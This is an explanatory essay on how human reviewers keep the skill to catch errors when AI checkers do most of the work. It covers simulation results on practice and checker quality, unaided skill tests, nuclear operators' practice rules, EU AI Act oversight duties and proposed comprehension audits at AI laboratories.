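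### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Suppose these staff did enough extra practice to add 1 to their d′². Their detection rate would rise from 50% to 61% without a checker, from 91.1% to about 93.5% with the middle checker, and by only a tenth of a percentage point with the best checker in Gan and Gan's example. The practice costs the same in each case, so a company with an excellent checker has little reason to pay for it.

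Gan and Gan simulate what a company would do with three different checkers if it weighed the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. The checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
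| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | none | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the company keeps a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, the company's staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the training would detect. The company foresaw this loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error, but it still found routine practice too expensive.

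The company is also right to want the best checker, because over many periods, including those when the checker is down, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weakest. But when the checker is down, the company with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other. If errors are more common at those times, perhaps because the same software update broke the checker and introduced the bugs, the average will make the best checker look safer than it is.

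All of these figures come from a simulation with invented settings, in which the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, for about eight periods at a stretch. No company would accept that from a tool it had bought, though it could be realistic if much of the company's work is too unfamiliar for the checker. Rarer failures would give the company even less reason to practise.

A better checker can also make practice more worthwhile, because skill and the checker can reinforce each other. In the model, this can happen only if staff are allowed to wrongly flag at most about 2% of sound changes and they detect fewer than half of the errors. Under that limit, reviewers can act only on very strong evidence. A weak reviewer and a weak checker seldom have enough evidence even together, so improving either makes the other more useful. Outside the model, some tools produce results that only an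 expert can interpret. Gan and Gan's conclusion therefore applies best to a checker that is already good and gives simple verdicts.

### Capable AI and reliable AI

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) take a different view of which improvements in AI weaken the case for practice. They separate capability (how good the AI's work is when it functions) from reliability (how often it functions). They consider a firm deciding how much work to give an employee who does it less well than the AI. Giving her more work lowers output now but keeps her skilled enough to take over when the AI fails.

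Because her future skill is useful to the firm only when the AI fails, a more capable AI doesn't change how much practice the firm wants her to have. A more reliable one does, since the firm will need her less often. Reliability also makes her skill harder to maintain, because she learns partly by handling the failures:

share of work needed to keep skill steady = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn, and π is how often the AI fails. In one of the paper's illustrations, where γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, an employee has to stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. She has to stay more involved when the AI is more reliable, as in Bainbridge's irony, although the exact numbers depend on how Singh and colleagues assume people learn.

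The two models differ because Gan and Gan assume that people also catch errors while the checker is working, so a better checker leaves them fewer errors to catch every day. This is closer to how code review works now. Anthropic's automated checker would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which leaves plenty for people to find. If AI became so good that human review added nothing on a normal day, Singh and colleagues' assumption would fit better, and the important factor would be how often AI failed.

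Singh and colleagues also work out which employees get the practice. A firm whose staff can't leave gives most of it to the least skilled, because they are the cheapest to bring up to an adequate standard. If staff can move between firms that all pay the same market wage, a firm can attract people by offering work that builds their skills, and it gains most by attracting those who are already nearly as good as the AI. Competition for staff can therefore shift practice from beginners to senior people, which would reduce deskilling but make never-skilling worse.

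### Enough skill to last until help arrives

A company might plan to retrain people once the checker has failed. The trouble is that errors keep arriving while they train. Suppose the company needs an expertise of 1 to meet its target, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the company starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with:

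1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

It therefore needs 37% more skill on the day of the failure than its target. It needs less if trainees who started earlier are about to qualify, or if staff regain skill by checking code by hand during the failure.

The company may not need any reserve of human skill. It could keep a second checker that works differently, or wait. In the earlier example of the payments engineer, the checker went down after lunch, and the company could have held her change until the next morning. Waiting is much harder if the work is urgent or the checker can't handle a new type of software.

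Reviewers can also flag changes more readily for a while when the checker fails. If the staff with the best checker then accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. They would also send back one in five good changes, which may be acceptable for a week but not for a year.

A company could instead set a minimum level of unaided skill, such as being able to detect half of the errors without the checker. In Gan and Gan's simulation, this adds no cost with the weakest or middle checker, because the company already keeps that much skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. Even then, the total is about a third lower than with the middle checker, so the better checker saves more than the minimum adds. Real costs may be very different.

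Another advantage of a minimum is that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail. Companies have little experience of rare failures, so these estimates are likely to be poor. But somebody still has to decide what the minimum should be, and they can't use the model to work out how many missed errors a hospital or a bank should accept.

### Tests with the checker off

A test needs cases with known answers, so Gan and Gan suggest planting errors in work that others have already verified. In AI research, a tester could let some of the test data leak into a model's training data, use the wrong statistical test or reverse a sign. Reviewers would then check a mixture of sound and faulty work without the automated checker. Such a test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

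The cases should also resemble those that staff would face in a real failure. If the checker is most likely to fail on unfamiliar software, a test on familiar software will make the reserve look stronger than it is.

A good test needs many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error for the staff in the middle example is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for d′². This is precise enough to show that the staff fall far short of detecting 90% of errors. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ to 0.16, because false alarms are rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate from only 100 cases.

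A test of 200 changes would be about a year's worth of reviewing for a typical developer at Google. Ten reviewers could take 20 changes each, which would show how well the team was doing but not who needed practice. Companies that want to test individuals will probably have to use short exercises instead of whole changes.

Measuring decline is harder still. In the simulation, staff with the middle checker would lose 0.37 of their d′² in one period without practice or training, which is less than half the standard error. About 75 reviewers would each have to take the 200-case test twice to give an 80% chance of detecting an average loss that small. After five periods the loss would be nearly four times as large, and about six reviewers would be enough. Thorough tests every year or two therefore make more sense than superficial tests every month.

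If the company also records how much each person has practised and trained between tests, it can estimate how fast skill fades and how much of it practice restores. Ordinary statistical methods would exaggerate the fading, because a reviewer who got lucky on the first test will usually score lower on the second even if her skill hasn't changed. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves and use one to correct for chance in the other.

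Gan and Gan also recommend testing people with the checker on, and testing the checker by itself. In the middle example, the checker alone would detect about 80% of errors and staff alone 50%. If they rely on different clues and staff make full use of the checker's reports, together they should detect 91.1%. If they detect only 85%, they may be relying on the same clues, or the cause may be automation bias. If the checker's own score falls from one year to the next, it may have begun to fail unnoticed.

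Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when AI fails, catching its errors, and combining human and AI judgement to get a better result than either would alone. A test with the checker off mainly measures whether reviewers can take over. A company that ran only that test might not notice that reviewers who do excellent work alone approve whatever the checker passes in their everyday work.

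### A trial that could settle the question

None of this establishes that a better checker makes people worse at finding errors. To find out, Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in a random order. Every team eventually gets it, which should make employers more willing to take part, and teams still waiting serve as a comparison. Researchers would test everyone without the tool, once before it arrived and again at intervals, and record how much unaided work people did between tests.

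The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison. In a staggered trial, a change in workload or type of software would affect the waiting teams too. Gan and Gan also propose giving extra training to randomly chosen teams to see whether it prevents a decline in skill.

The trial could easily show that the worry is exaggerated. Reviewers might practise less and do just as well, or a few days of training a year might be enough to maintain their skills. But the trial would have to last long enough for skills to fade, and employers may not want to use the same checker for several years while better ones keep appearing. We would also learn more about experienced reviewers than about beginners, unless the teams included some beginners.

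### Seven shifts a quarter

Operators at American nuclear plants must meet a strict practice requirement. *Conditions of licenses*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a licensed operator of a power reactor to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before returning. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and every procedure for handing over between shifts.

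Most shifts are uneventful, so operators get little practice at handling emergencies. They must therefore also pass a yearly operating test and a comprehensive written examination as part of a refresher programme that lasts at most two years, according to FindLaw's copy of a related rule. They rehearse specified faults each year, on a simulator where necessary. Inspectors from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, watch both control rooms and refresher training, normally every quarter. These requirements are much stricter than asking airlines to encourage manual flying.

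Gan and Gan suggest adapting these rules to people who check AI's work. Reviewers would check a minimum amount of work without AI, take a regular unaided test, and work under supervision for a while if they fell below the standard. The minimum would depend on the share of errors the company had to detect, rather than being a fixed number of hours. That is sensible, since an hour spent approving easy changes would teach a reviewer very little.

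Reactors are easier to regulate than AI oversight, though, because there are few of them and their controls stay much the same for years. A regulator of AI reviewers would have to keep updating the tests and would need its own experts to do so.

### What the European Union requires

European law comes closest to a general duty to have competent overseers of AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 contains the duty to assign competent overseers and also covers their training and authority.

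Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the delay covers both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

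The European Commission's *AI Act* lists marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit among the sensitive uses, and gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a regulated product. Writing software and doing AI research are not in themselves high-risk uses, so an AI laboratory could let its reviewers' skills fade without breaking these rules.

The Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent or how anyone should check that they could manage without part of the system. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist to oversee an AI system in 2028 and never test her without it. If she became much worse at reading scans unaided, the hospital might no longer be meeting its duty to use competent people, but it would have no evidence either way.

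Technical standards could fill the gap, since a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. They could still add a regular test of unaided skill to one of the unfinished standards.

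Lawmakers may be reluctant to require each person to meet a set standard. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that a draft of the 2026 amendments told companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI but did not require them to guarantee that each person reached a particular level. The provision covered general knowledge of AI rather than overseers' competence, but an unaided test for overseers would probably meet the same resistance.

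### Can the researchers explain what they built?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues called for "comprehension audits" at AI laboratories, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. The auditors might choose a new training method or an experiment run by hundreds of AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would have to explain it, however little of it they wrote.

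The auditors study the work first, then give the team short notice of a meeting of about 90 minutes, similar to a doctoral oral exam. Team members may use AI to find a file or display a chart, but not to answer questions. They have to explain in detail how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their choices. They need to know the results well, but not in as much detail. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

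If the team fails, the laboratory can't release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until someone understands that work. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not face discipline, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

A laboratory wouldn't have to audit everything. If each audit has the same independent chance of uncovering a failure, then:

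chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If teams don't understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore reveal widespread ignorance, but they are likely to miss a single important experiment that a team misunderstood. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to look for warning signs, such as code that nobody seems to have read.

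Public software projects already show one warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review at 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 completed changes per quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Since there is nearly three times as much code, reviewers are probably writing about as many comments in total as before. This suggests that their attention hasn't grown with the amount of code, not that they have become lazy.

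No laboratory has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting preparation such as giving the auditors access. That is very little time for a company with thousands of employees. The company would lose more if a failed audit delayed a release while competitors went ahead.

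The audits would not measure unaided skill in Gan and Gan's sense. An engineer may explain a program's design perfectly but miss a planted bug in it, or find the bug while hardly understanding the program's purpose. Engineers could also cram for the audits, and short notice may not prevent this when an AI tutor can explain the work in an evening.

A team also passes if one person can answer each question, so a laboratory could pass for years by relying on a few veterans. One part of the proposal would discourage this. When the only person who understands an important system leaves, those who keep building on it would have about two months to show that they understand it. A laboratory that had trained no successors would then have to stop that work. Auditors could go further by asking the newest team member to answer first.

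### Who should pay?

A company keeps more skill when it bears more of the harm from its mistakes. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle checker, a company that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much expertise as one that bears all of it. When the checker fails, the first company's staff detect 23% of errors, compared with 50% at the second. Making companies liable for the harm they cause customers would therefore give them a reason to keep people in practice.

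Liability alone would not be enough, because the company whose staff detected only 21.5% of errors was already paying for all the harm. If society wants people who can take over from AI on any given day, somebody has to require it. There is a good case for making the company that uses the AI pay for it, since that company also keeps the savings. Nuclear plants already run their own refresher training.

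A rule that every company must have reviewers who can pass a test unaided would keep existing experts in practice and raise demand for new ones. But it would not ensure that companies pay to train beginners, since the cheapest way to comply might be to poach experts from other companies. Combining the rule with a British-style training levy would work better than either alone.

An outsider should choose the planted errors, no matter who pays for the test. A company that sets its own test can make it easy, and its managers will be tempted to if a bad result would delay a product. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Neither agreement covers testing whether staff understand what they approve, but these evaluators could start doing so without waiting for a new law.
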